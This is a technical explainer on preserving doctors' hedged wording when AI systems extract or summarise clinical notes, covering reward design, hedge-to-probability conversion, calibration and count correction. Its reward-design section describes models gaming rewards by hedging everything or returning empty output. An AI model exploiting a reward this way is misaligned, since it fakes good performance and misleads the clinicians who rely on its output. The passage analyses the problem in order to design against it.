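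Oversampling repeats the rare examples instead. Showing each of the 50 "possible" statements 19 times gives the same balance as the weights above. Neither method adds new wording, and a model can memorise 50 sentences without learning to recognise unfamiliar hedges. Collecting more hedged examples is slower but supplies the missing variety.

Both methods also treat the statuses as unrelated categories, although "possible" lies between "absent" and "present". A loss function can include that order. *GreenRFM* compares five treatments of uncertain labels for image models, and one of them uses such a loss.

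### Contrasting pairs

If radiologists hedge most mentions of pneumonia in the training reports but state most fractures plainly, a model can score well by predicting the status from the condition named and ignoring the hedge. Training on pairs such as "pneumonia at the right base" and "possible pneumonia at the right base" removes that shortcut, because the two phrases have different labels but differ only in the hedge.

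Badly chosen pairs teach the model new shortcuts. If every pair uses "possible", the model may learn that word and still miss "cannot be excluded". If adding a hedge always changes the label, the model may learn that any hedge in a sentence makes every finding uncertain. It will then label the swelling in "ankle swelling, likely due to a sprain" as uncertain. The training set also needs findings that stay "present" even when the sentence hedges something else, such as the effusion in "possible pneumonia with a 2 cm pleural effusion".

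The nearest evidence comes from prompting rather than training. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini several statements at once, its F1 rose by 10.5 points for "probable" and 9.2 for "possible", but fell by 3.2 for matters the writer could not settle and 4.8 for conditions still to be checked. Seeing statements together seems to help the model distinguish neighbouring degrees of doubt, but makes it somewhat worse at identifying statuses that don't fit well on the same scale. The statements in each group weren't matched pairs, so training on matched pairs could give different results.

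### Rewarding a match with the source

Fine-tuning works well when each example has one correct answer, but a summary can be faithful in many wordings, so a single reference summary is a poor target. Preference training and reinforcement learning instead use judgments of the model's whole outputs.

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the builder supplies pairs of outputs for the same note, for instance a summary that keeps "possible pneumonia" and one that says "pneumonia". For each output, let r be its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting model. The loss for the pair is:

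loss = −ln σ(β × ln(r of the preferred output / r of the other)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The constant β controls how strongly the ratio affects the loss. At the start, both values of r are 1, so the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the faithful summary and halves the probability of the other, the ratio is 4, and with β = 0.5 the loss falls to 0.405. The loss keeps falling as the ratio grows. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that this pushes models towards overconfident output probabilities. So a model could learn to keep the doctor's "possible" while its own confidence scores become less trustworthy.

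Reinforcement learning needs only a score, called a reward. In GRPO, a common method, the model produces several outputs for the same input, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Two error rates give a simple reward for status:

reward = 1 − collapse rate − over-hedging rate

Suppose a note lists eight findings as present and two as possible. The table compares this reward with a one-sided version that penalises only collapse, and with a fuller version that also subtracts the share of findings left out.

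| Output | Collapse only | Collapse and over-hedging | Omissions too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every status correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of the two hedges lost | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Everything "present" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything "possible" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No findings at all | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the one-sided reward, hedging every finding scores as well as reading the note correctly and is far easier to learn. The over-hedging term penalizes that strategy, but an empty output still gets full marks. The terms also need weights that reflect the harm of each error. In this note, one collapse lowers the reward by 0.5 and one false hedge by 0.125, only because there are fewer hedged findings than unhedged ones.

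### Hedging as a way to earn reward

Models do exploit rewards in this way. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes training a model to write long image captions, with a penalty for each error. A caption can avoid errors by saying "possibly" or "A or B", so the researchers multiplied the reward by a further factor:

exp(−c × max(0, number of vague phrases − free allowance))

Here c sets the strength of the penalty, and the allowance for vague phrases depends on the caption's length. Captions contained 0.89 vague phrases per 100 words with the penalty and 1.75 without it. Using this penalty in a medical summariser would be a mistake, because it would penalise a faithful summary of a note full of justified hedges. The allowance would have to depend on how the source hedges each statement.

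Putting too much weight on a sensible goal can have a similar effect. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions from retrieved evidence. Raising the weight on faithfulness from 0.5, the best setting, to 1.0 increased the faithfulness score from 82.6 to 86.2, but the model began to hedge and its accuracy fell from 75.12% to 74.05%.

For prose, the reward also needs a measure of certainty. Belem and colleagues built a judge that scores rewrites from −2 (the source is clearly more certain) to 2 (the rewrite is clearly more certain), so a reward that penalizes shifts in either direction could be 1 − |score|/2. But training could teach a model to exploit the judge's quirks. The ready-made questions in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* would be riskier, since four of the six cover only overstated certainty. Used alone, those four would reward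 a model for hedging everything.

### Work that trains for status directly

Very little published work trains models to keep the status. *ChestPheNoT* comes closest for extraction. It fine-tunes a model, then applies GRPO with a reward based mainly on the average of precision and recall over pairs of finding and status. If a report contains an uncertain pneumonia and a present effusion, and the model labels both "present", one of the two pairs matches and this part of the reward is 0.5. Labelling both "uncertain" also gives 0.5, so neither error scores higher. An output with no findings scores zero if the report has any.

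This stage added little. The 3B model's macro-F1 for status changed by −0.4, +1.0 and +1.5 points on the three test sets, with one training run for each version. The researchers call the stage an optional refinement. One likely reason for the small effect is that the reward used the same CheXbert labels as the fine-tuning, so it added no new information about hedges.

Other projects reward related qualities. In *GLoC-EHR* (2026), a model that reasons over patient records gets credit for a statement only if it matches an event in the record, including whether the event is negated or part of the family history. A similar rule could cover "possible". *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) describes training a model to write notes from consultations by rewarding claims that follow from the conversation. A strict checker would reject "pneumonia" when the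 doctor said "possible pneumonia", but in a note with 40 claims, one such error barely changes the score. *UR2-MLLM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on radiologists' hedges linked to regions of chest X-rays. The uncertainty there comes from an image, so the model has no source sentence whose status it could preserve.

No study that trains a summariser specifically to keep a source's hedges has come to light, though one may exist.

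### Teaching a model to express its own doubt

More research concerns a model's doubt about its own answers. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) built training data from inconsistencies among a model's answers. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions and estimated the model's confidence in each answer as the share of the other nine that did not contradict it. If six of the nine were compatible, confidence was 0.67, which their table of hedges matched to "likely". Either another model worked the hedge into the answer, or a program appended a phrase such as "It is likely". They then trained the original model on the hedged answers.

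The faithfulness measure compares how certain an answer sounds with how consistently the model gives it. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0.5 means no relation between the two.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | Trained, hedge appended | Trained, hedge worked in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

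The 13B model did almost as well on two other sets of questions, and its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points. But some outputs would be risky to put in a record. When asked who directed a film, the trained model answered that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. Elsley was the model's best guess, but a reader or an extraction system would take the sentence to mean that he probably didn't direct the film.

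Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, used rewards instead. Their models attach a confidence score to each sentence and earn rewards mainly for scores that match their consistency, with further terms for accuracy, calibration and format. The model also predicts what share of its scores are faithful. If the prediction is 0.9 and the true share 0.6, its self-assessment is worth:

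Z = 1 − (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.91

When an output's faithfulness reward is above the group average, training multiplies the excess by 1 + Z, here 1.91. Good outputs with accurate self-assessment therefore get the strongest reinforcement. In a separate stage, another model turns the scores into hedges, so a builder can change their wording without retraining.

The researchers trained on 2,000 questions and tested on ten datasets, with a revised faithfulness measure whose scores aren't directly comparable with those above.

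| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuning as in Eikema and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With self-assessment | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| With self-assessment, scores turned into hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen. Self-assessment mattered most for Qwen, which ordinary reinforcement learning had made slightly less faithful.

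### From the model's doubt to the doctor's

These methods reduce the gap between how certain an output sounds and how consistent the model is. A system that records a doctor's doubt has a different target, which is to keep the output's expressed certainty close to that of the source.

The fine-tuning recipe could even reinforce collapse if applied unchanged. Suppose a model reads "Possible pneumonia at the right base" ten times and answers "pneumonia" every time. No answer contradicts another, so its confidence is 1, and the recipe would label the answer "certain".

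The techniques should transfer better than the trained models. A builder could replace the consistency score with the status in the source and keep the rest of the procedure. Changing only the hedge in a sentence, as Eikema and colleagues did, is also an easy way to make contrasting pairs. Liu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can take the order of confidence scores into account, and a reward for status could likewise penalize changing "possible" to "probable" less than changing it to "present". Their separate wording stage lowered average faithfulness by at most 0.02 on the two models above, which is mildly encouraging for systems that store a status first and write the summary from it.

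None of this has been tested directly yet. Neither study measured whether its training changes how often a model drops a hedge from a document, or whether a model trained to voice its own doubt starts adding doubt to a doctor's definite statements. Eikema and colleagues say it remains to be seen how their method works on summaries with several claims. A builder who tries this kind of training should measure how often the model drops hedges and how often it adds them, both before and after training. The test notes should come from a hospital that supplied no training text, and should include hedges that the training examples did not contain.

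## Turning hedge words into probabilities

A database can store a number such as 0.3, or a range such as 0.2 to 0.4, instead of the label "possible". Software can average numbers, sort them and compare them with a threshold. They can also be used to train a model as soft labels, which are training targets expressed as probabilities. But a doctor who writes "possible pneumonia" gives no number, so someone has to assign one.

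### Kent's odds

In March 1951, a joint estimate by US intelligence agencies called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had helped approve the wording, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls answering about 65:35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the official's team had assumed. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the sentence, and their odds ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

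Kent and a colleague made a chart that matched phrases to numbers. They abandoned a first version with 11 phrases because their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. The second version had five levels between certainty and impossibility.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
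| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

The table has no row for "possible". Kent wanted analysts to keep the word for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to modify it with words such as "serious". Kent also recognised an everyday use in which "possible" means low odds, below 40, 30 or 20%. Doctors may use the word in either sense, so a probability field must allow empty values.

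The chart never became standard. In a note later attached to Kent's essay, the CIA acknowledged that the attempt to quantify such judgments did not prevail.

### How far readers agree

At about the same time, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on other expressions. People still disagree most about "possible". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes Mosteller and Youtz's review of 20 studies and 52 expressions, in which people broadly agreed on most of the words but split over "possible". Some placed it near zero and others near 50%, so probably few of them meant the average, which was about 37%.

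Averages can hide disagreement about how much certainty a hedge word expresses. In *Communication in radiology*, a survey at a cancer centre, individual respondents ranked terms of certainty very differently, but the mean ranking of "suggestive of" was nearly the same among radiologists (7.8) and the physicians who read their reports (7.6).

### Why a distribution loses less

*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) represents each certainty phrase as a probability distribution. One person may use "likely" for anything from 60% to 90%, and another may use it for a different range. A single figure discards both the range and the differences between people.

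One approach represents hedge words as beta distributions, which are curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters. In its illustration, "Maybe" is Beta(2, 2), a broad curve centred on 0.5. Beta(20, 20) has the same centre but is much narrower. Suppose a clinic calls back every patient whose chance of pneumonia might be above 0.7. About 22% of Beta(2, 2) lies above 0.7, compared with less than 1% of Beta(20, 20). A database that stores only 0.5 for both loses this difference.

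"Possible" may need a mixture of two beta curves, one for each of the two groups of readers who interpret it differently. A single beta curve can have at most one hump between 0 and 1.

### Checking radiologists' words against CT scans

Wang and colleagues used these distributions to test whether radiologists' hedges match what later scans show. They collected 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital, all from January to September 2023. They treated the X-ray report as the prediction and the more detailed CT report as the truth. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, extracted each condition and its certainty phrase. They took each phrase's distribution from a survey of radiologists.

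An ordinary calibration check sorts predictions into bins, such as 0.4 to 0.5, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share that came true. A phrase with a distribution doesn't belong to one bin, so Wang and colleagues let each report count in every bin, weighted by how much of its phrase's distribution lies there:

observed rate in a bin = sum of (weight × outcome) / sum of weights

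Suppose 15% of the distribution for "possible" and 5% of the distribution for "likely" fall between 0.4 and 0.5. If CT confirms 30 of 100 "possible" findings and 80 of 100 "likely" ones, the observed rate in that bin is

(0.15 × 30 + 0.05 × 80) / (0.15 × 100 + 0.05 × 100) = 0.425

That is close to the middle of the bin, so calibration there is good. The overall calibration error is the average gap across 100 such bins, weighted by each bin's share of the data.

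Radiologists tended to be underconfident when they used phrases such as "possibly", meaning that the findings proved true more often than the wording suggested, and overconfident when they used phrases such as "likely". They were also generally underconfident about atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and overconfident about infection. Individual radiologists preferred different hedge words, with one favouring "may" and another "likely".

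To find better wording, the researchers then calculated how much the calibration error would change if one phrase replaced another, for every pair of phrases. They used an optimisation method called optimal transport to choose replacements that reduced the error without changing the overall mix of phrases too much. For oedema (fluid in the lungs), the recommended replacement for "present" and "likely" was "may". The replacements also reduced the error on reports held back for testing.

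This is advice for radiologists. A conversion system shouldn't apply it to their notes, because the status has to match what they wrote.

The results also cover only patients whose doctors ordered a CT, so the rates may not hold for patients who had only an X-ray. Llama's extraction errors could also be mistaken for poor calibration, and Llama was slightly less accurate on the CT reports.

### Ranking 42 hedging phrases

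*Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) assigns a probability to each hedged finding without asking people to rate every phrase. Earlier attempts to collect such ratings were unreliable because experts disagreed. The researchers started with 1,473 annotated chest X-ray reports containing 2,066 hedged findings and proceeded in four steps.

1. Gemini extracted the words that hedged each finding. The 42 phrases that occurred at least ten times formed the vocabulary, led by "or" (373 times), "likely" (239) and "may" (215).
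2. Four language models compared the phrases two at a time, using real sentences with the finding hidden, and chose the one that sounded more certain. Each model made 8,610 comparisons. TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games, turned the "wins" into a score for each phrase.
3. The models compared each of the 2,066 original sentences with phrases of similar rank until its own score settled. Two sentences with "probably" could therefore end up with different scores.
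4. A formula converted the score μ into a probability.

For the formula, two radiologists each read ten sentences with the lowest-ranked phrase, "less likely", and ten with the highest, "most likely". Their average probabilities were 0.170 and 0.839. An S-shaped curve through those points gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.089 × (μ − 24.89)))

A sentence with a score of 30 gets a probability of 0.61.

Six doctors judged 50 pairs of phrases and on average agreed with the ranking on 78% of them. The hedged findings had a mean probability of 0.46. For pneumonia, which was hedged in almost half of its mentions, the probabilities ranged from 0.10 to 0.87, and a single "uncertain" label would have merged them all. Once the ranking existed, placing the 2,066 findings in it cost $92, or about 4.5 cents each.

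The evidence for the order of the phrases is much stronger than the evidence for their probabilities. Two radiologists set both ends of the scale, and the shape of the curve determines the values in between. Rabaey and colleagues didn't check whether findings assigned a probability of 0.6 were true 60% of the time.

They also address what they call implicit uncertainty, where a radiologist names a diagnosis but doesn't mention the signs that usually accompany it. Experts listed the typical signs of 14 diagnoses, keeping those present in more than 80% of cases. A program then added 4,761 unmentioned signs to the data and gave each the status and probability of its diagnosis. A definite diagnosis of heart failure can therefore produce a definite enlarged heart, even though the 80% threshold means that almost one in five of these patients may not have one. In a record of what the text asserts,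 these signs are "not documented", but they can go in a separate table of derived entries if needed.

### What readers understand and what proves true

A probability assigned to "possible" can represent how likely readers take the word to mean a finding is, which surveys and rankings estimate. It can also represent how often findings that a particular doctor or hospital called "possible" turned out to be real, which only follow-up can show.

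Suppose a hospital recorded 400 findings as "possible", later tests settled all of them, and 120 were confirmed. The observed rate is 120/400, or 0.30. The Brier score measures how well a stored number p matches such outcomes. It is the average squared difference between p and the result, which is 1 for a confirmed finding and 0 for an excluded one, so lower is better. For these 400 findings it is

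0.30 × (1 − p)² + 0.70 × p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.30)²

| Stored number | Where it comes from | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | The hospital's own rate | 0.21 |
| 0.37 | Average human reading of "possible" | 0.21 |
| 0.51 | Average reading by 19 language models | 0.25 |
| 0 | "Possible" recorded as absent | 0.30 |
| 1 | "Possible" recorded as present | 0.70 |

Petridis and colleagues reported the two readings of "possible". In this example, the human average is almost as good as the local rate, while recording every "possible" as present more than triples the score. Recording every one as absent does less damage, but only because most of the findings were false. If 280 of the 400 had been confirmed, the scores for 0 and 1 would be swapped.

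Even the best single number leaves a score of 0.21, because it doesn't distinguish the 120 real findings from the others. Storing a separate rate for each doctor helps a little. If one doctor wrote half of the reports and 40% of that doctor's "possible" findings were confirmed, against 20% for a colleague who wrote the rest, storing each doctor's own rate lowers the score to 0.20.

Missing follow-up is a bigger problem. If nobody tested 100 of the 400 patients, the 120 confirmed cases are 40% of the 300 tested. The true rate for all 400 could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the untested patients had the condition, to 55%, if all of them did. A hospital that publishes a rate should say how many findings remained unresolved.

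### How language models read and use the words

A developer might ask a language model directly what probability a hedge word expresses. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models about 11 expressions, ten times each and without context. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but generally gave them higher probabilities. The gap was largest for "possible". Several of the leading models became less consistent on that word when they had to explain their answers.

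In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-3.5 matched human readings of 17 expressions better than GPT-4 did, so newer models do not necessarily interpret hedge words more like people do. According to Petridis and colleagues, *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that models give the same expression a higher probability when they treat the statement as true, and that this effect is much larger in models than in people. A model might therefore give "possible" a higher probability when it appears beside a common disease, for reasons unrelated to the doctor's wording.

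A small specialised model can convert hedges more accurately than a large general model given a prompt. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, trained one on sentences that people had scored from 0 to 100. Its mean squared error was 51 (a typical miss of about 7 points), compared with 183 (about 14 points) for GPT-5 with a prompt. The researchers kept only 12,762 of 50,000 human scores, discarding those far from the average for each level of confidence. Some of the discarded scores were careless answers, but the filter must also have removed real disagreement. The sentences were AI answers to trivia questions, so the model would need testing on clinical notes.

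Converting a stored number back into words introduces further errors. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models samples from a simulated prediction and asked them to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The models usually chose consistently, but their phrases did not reliably follow the order of the numbers, especially for certainty. The topic, such as cancer or restaurant recommendations, also affected their choices. Supplying the exact figures reduced this effect, but the models remained poorly calibrated. A fixed table that maps numbers to phrases avoids these errors and takes almost no computation.

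The words that models use for their own doubt need separate treatment. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured how consistent 13 models' answers were when the models used each hedge. A hedge's average consistency on one set of questions predicted its consistency elsewhere with an error of 0.08 to 0.16 on similar questions and 0.12 to 0.29 on a different kind of task. "Probably" can therefore mean one thing in an AI-written note and another in the same model's answer to a science question.

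Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled a table of numerical values for 115 expressions from human studies and found that it didn't fit models well. Their method, VOCAL, instead records the hedges in each of a model's answers and whether the answer was right, then adjusts the hedges' values until they best predict which answers are correct. A hospital could apply the same method to doctors' hedges and later test results. With one hedge per finding and plenty of data, the method gives the observed rate for each hedge, such as the 0.30 in the example above.

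### Confidence in the extraction

Model confidence, the likelihood that the AI system read the text correctly, is separate from all of these numbers. The usual estimate uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each token, or piece of a word, as it writes its output. If a status consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.60, their geometric mean is √(0.99 × 0.60), or about 0.77.

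A model's token probabilities are generally a better guide to whether its answer is right than its stated confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* measures how well each separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o's token probabilities scored 0.87, and its stated confidence scored 0.70. But *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* warns that a high token probability may show only that a phrase is fluent. The system it describes scores token probability and hedging in the output separately.

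*CeRTS* (Schimmelpfennig, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for forms that allow only a few values. Software examines all the likely ways the model could have filled in the form, not just the one it produced, and adds up the probability of each value. On lung cancer discharge summaries, the method separated right from wrong extractions better than the previous leading method for all eight models tested. It performed poorly with DeepSeek-R1, apparently because that model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

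A system can use these scores to abstain, leaving an item for a person when its confidence score is below a threshold. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) tested two models on 100 chest X-ray reports. On half of the labelled items, they found the lowest threshold at which no more than 10% of accepted items were wrong, and then applied it to the other half.

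| | GPT-4.1 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| "Uncertain" labels that were correct | 31% | 44% |
| Findings rejected: present | 52% | 0.2% |
| Findings rejected: absent | 63% | 0% |
| Findings rejected: uncertain | 100% | 100% |

No confidence threshold made the "uncertain" labels reliable enough. Only 31% of GPT-4.1's "uncertain" labels were right, and its calibration error on them was 0.53. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.83. One reason may be that Shrestha and Kim calculated confidence over the words of the extracted finding. A model can easily copy "pneumonia" from a report, so the score can be high even when the status is wrong. It would be better to calculate confidence for the status value itself.

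The threshold also has to be set on the same kind of text it will be applied to. GPT-4.1 was mostly underconfident on drug labels, where 98% of its extractions were correct.

A system that abstains on uncertain reports can still accept a doubtful hedge. *RadAnnotate* processed 55% to 90% of reports automatically, with match scores of 0.86 to 0.92, and sent the rest to experts. It accepted a report if 90% or 95% of its findings passed their thresholds. A report with 20 findings could therefore be accepted with one that failed, and that one could be the report's only hedge. Deciding whether to accept each finding separately would prevent this.

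Model confidence needs its own field because someone may have to combine it with the other numbers later. Suppose a system is 90% sure that a status is "possible" and 10% sure that it is "present". If 30% of "possible" findings and 95% of "present" ones prove true, the chance that the patient has the condition is

0.90 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.365

If the database stores only 0.365, a reader can't tell how much of the doubt was the doctor's and how much was the system's. The entry for the woman's pneumonia could instead record the two separately.

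| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Possible |
| Quoted words | "Possible pneumonia at the right base" |
| Usual reading of the phrase | 0.37, from published surveys |
| Observed rate | 0.30, from 400 findings at this hospital |
| Model confidence in the status | 0.98 |

### False precision, context and legal caution

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that fixed odds gave language a "bogus precision". A figure of 0.30 does look like a measurement, but the doctor may have chosen the word behind it without thinking of odds. Storing a 95% interval helps; for 120 confirmed findings out of 400, it is 0.26 to 0.35. Keeping the original word beside the number matters even more, because a later user who distrusts the number can use the word instead. A yes/no field is often more misleading than a number, because it in effect stores a probability of 1 or 0.

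Context is harder to deal with. Rabaey and colleagues point out that "probably pneumonia" and "probably pneumonia given patient history" express different degrees of certainty. "Possible" may also prove true more often for a common condition than for a rare one. Estimating a separate rate for each phrase and condition would solve this, but there is rarely enough data. With 42 phrases and 14 diagnoses there are 588 combinations, so 2,066 hedged findings would supply only three or four for each on average.

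A compromise is to pull rates from small samples towards the overall rate. If a new doctor has written "possible" ten times and six were confirmed, the raw rate is 0.60. Adding 20 imaginary findings at the hospital's rate of 0.30 gives (6 + 6)/(10 + 20), or 0.40. The doctor's own results count for more as they accumulate. Duan and colleagues do something similar for rare phrases by keeping their numbers close to those of phrases with similar meanings.

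Doctors also hedge for reasons other than doubt about the diagnosis. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* lists fear of legal trouble and a wish to soften bad news among these reasons. A number based on what readers understand by "cannot exclude" doesn't account for defensive hedging. The observed rate adjusts for the habit, because if a doctor adds "cannot exclude pneumonia" to every report, few of those findings will be confirmed. But the doctor uses the same words for serious warnings, which then get the same low number, so a low rate is a poor reason to skip follow-up.

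Hedges carry information even when some of the wording is defensive. In *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, patients whose reports expressed more certainty were more likely to have appendicitis. Reviewers who reassessed the wording without looking at the scans again cut the share of indeterminate reports from 15.5% to 12.0%, so some of the vagueness came from the wording rather than the images. A hospital can reduce this vagueness by agreeing on a few phrases with its radiologists, which would also give each phrase enough cases to estimate how often the condition is present.

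## What lost hedges do to counts, studies and payments

Take the hospital where follow-up confirmed 120 of 400 "possible" findings, and suppose that each of the 400 was a possible pneumonia in a different patient. Another 600 patients have notes that state pneumonia outright, and 95% of those diagnoses are right. The number of patients who really have pneumonia is then

600 × 0.95 + 400 × 0.30 = 690

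An AI system reads the 1,000 notes and fills in a yes/no field. It records the 600 stated diagnoses as "yes". Of the 400 patients whose diagnosis is only "possible", it records 160 (40%) as "yes" and 240 as "no". The table compares this system with two that treat every hedge alike.

| What happens to "possible" | Recorded cases | Real cases among them | Share that are real | Share of the 690 found |
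|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% become "yes" | 760 | 618 | 81% | 90% |
| All become "yes" | 1,000 | 690 | 69% | 100% |
| All become "no" | 600 | 570 | 95% | 83% |

None of the three gives a count of 690. A system that keeps the status records 600 patients as Present and 400 as Possible, and anyone who knows how often the diagnosis is correct for each status can estimate the true count with the sum above. The estimate depends on the accuracy of those two rates. If 40% of the hedged diagnoses were real, 690 would be 40 patients too low.

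A total can be correct even when some of the records behind it are wrong. At a collapse rate of 22.5%, the yes/no field would show the correct total of 690 pneumonia cases, but 93 of those patients wouldn't have pneumonia, and 93 patients who did would be missing from the count.

### Why a bigger database doesn't help

If a typist enters "yes" for "no" about as often as "no" for "yes", the mistakes roughly cancel in the total. Collapse only adds cases, so it inflates the total unless the system loses about as many real cases elsewhere. With 1,000 notes, the 95% interval for the share of patients recorded as having pneumonia is 73.4% to 78.6%. With 100,000 notes, it is 75.7% to 76.3%. The true share is 69% in both cases, so the extra notes make researchers more confident in a wrong figure.

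Comparisons over time would still be valid if the error stayed constant, but it can change with every new model or prompt. If a software update raises the collapse rate from 10% to 40%, recorded cases go from 640 to 760. That looks like a 19% rise in pneumonia, though no more patients have it than before.

False cases also weaken the apparent effect of a treatment. Suppose a drug cuts deaths among pneumonia patients from 20% to 10% and does nothing for anyone else. Only 81% of the 760 recorded cases can benefit, so a study comparing treated and untreated patients from this group would show deaths falling by about 8 percentage points instead of 10. Leaving out every hedged patient avoids most of this problem, but the study then covers only people whose pneumonia was easy to diagnose.

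The same errors can make a good diagnostic test look bad. For example, a test might be right for 95% of the ill and 95% of the well in a group of 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill. If a language model supplies the reference labels and correctly labels 90% of the ill patients and 95% of the well ones, it labels 135 people ill, 45 of whom are well. If the test's errors are unrelated to the model's, the test flags about 88 of those 135, so its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) appears to be 65% instead of 95%. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) reports simulations of this kind. At 10% prevalence, every estimate of the test's sensitivity fell below the true value whenever the labelling model was right for fewer than 95% of the well patients.

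### Correcting the total

Epidemiologists have a standard method for correcting a count made with an imperfect test, published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. Applying it to a categorical record requires the record's sensitivity (the share of real cases recorded as cases) and specificity (the share of people without the condition who are recorded as not having it).

true share = (recorded share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

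In the pneumonia example, the system records 618 of the 690 real cases, so its sensitivity is 0.896. Of the 310 patients without pneumonia it records 168 as "no", so its specificity is 0.542. The corrected share is

(0.760 + 0.542 − 1) / (0.896 + 0.542 − 1) = 0.69

The formula also works for labels made by a language model, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains. People label a sample to supply the two rates. The formula corrects only the total and doesn't identify the 142 false cases, which remain in the database.

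The correction can go badly wrong when the rates were measured somewhere else. Suppose a second hospital uses the same software, but its doctors hedge more, with 300 stated diagnoses and 700 "possible" ones. If 95% of the stated diagnoses and 30% of the possible ones are again correct, 495 patients have pneumonia. The software again records 40% of the possible diagnoses as definite, so it counts 580 cases. Correcting that count with the first hospital's sensitivity and specificity gives 279, which is much further from the truth than the uncorrected count. The software treats hedges the same way in both hospitals, but sensitivity and specificity also depend on the share of notes that are hedged. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns of a related problem in content moderation. If the labeller makes more mistakes on certain kinds of item,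 error rates from a convenient sample will produce the wrong correction.

Small validation samples are another weakness. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) work through a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, mostly because the specificity estimate came from only 32 people without HIV. They also note that the formula has no answer when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, since the test is then no better than chance, and that badly matched rates can produce a share below 0 or above 1. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that checks transaction software and reported no faults in one set of conversations. The formula can't turn that recorded rate of zero into a positive number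 for any judge that beats chance, however many faults there are.

The error rates also have to be measured in the same unit as the count, so a rate for single statements can't correct a count of patients. If a patient's file contains five hedged mentions of pneumonia, and the system has an independent 10% chance of turning each one into "yes", the chance that at least one becomes "yes" is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

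### Codes for conditions that doctors only checked for

Human coders lost hedges long before language models did. Burles, Innes and colleagues (2017) checked every visit coded as a pulmonary embolism (PE) at four Calgary emergency departments between July 2013 and January 2015 (*Limitations of pulmonary embolism ICD-10 codes in emergency department administrative data*). Of 1,453 patients with the code, 257 (17.7%) had no clot. For 193 of these, the doctor had written something like "rule out PE" or "query PE", and the tests had come back negative.

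A text search found another 404 "query" patients whom the coders had given a suitable code, such as one for chest pain. In total, the coders recorded 193 of 597 hedged diagnoses (32%) as confirmed. Canada has a "Q" prefix for uncertain diagnoses, and Burles and colleagues suggest that coders should use it more.

The coders also missed 117 patients who had a clot, so the true number was 1,313, and the codes overstated it by 11%. The real error rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers looked for scan results only where the code and the doctor's written diagnosis disagreed.

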